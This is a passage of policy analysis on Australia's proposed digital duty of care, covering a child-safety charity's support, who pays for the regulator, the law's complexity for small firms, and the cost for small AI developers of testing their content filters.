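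Supporters of the duty think the harm children already suffer outweighs its cost. In *A digital duty of care could be a…*, the Alannah & Madeline Foundation, an Australian child-safety charity, welcomed the idea because it could address deeper causes of harm, including algorithms, addictive design and AI. The charity also highlighted a proposal that technology companies should pay for the regulator's work. That would shift the cost of enforcement away from taxpayers, but smaller companies would need protection from fees set for the largest ones.

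For small developers, the law's complexity may be a bigger problem than the price of a filter. Communications Alliance expected smaller organisations to find the standards even harder to understand than its own experts did. The government accepted that small or low-risk services might believe the duty of care applied to them and do unnecessary work. Wells has since said that the law does not cover low-risk small businesses, giving a café's or a bookkeeper's website as examples.

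A two-person company that builds a photo editor on another company's model is small but not low-risk, and a general exemption for small companies would have covered some nudify providers. Small companies can often switch on their supplier's filter or add a small guard model cheaply. Testing the result costs more because it requires thousands of varied prompts, reliable graders and legal advice. Suppliers could reduce that cost by testing common combinations of model and filter once and sharing the results, so each small customer would only have to test what it had changed.
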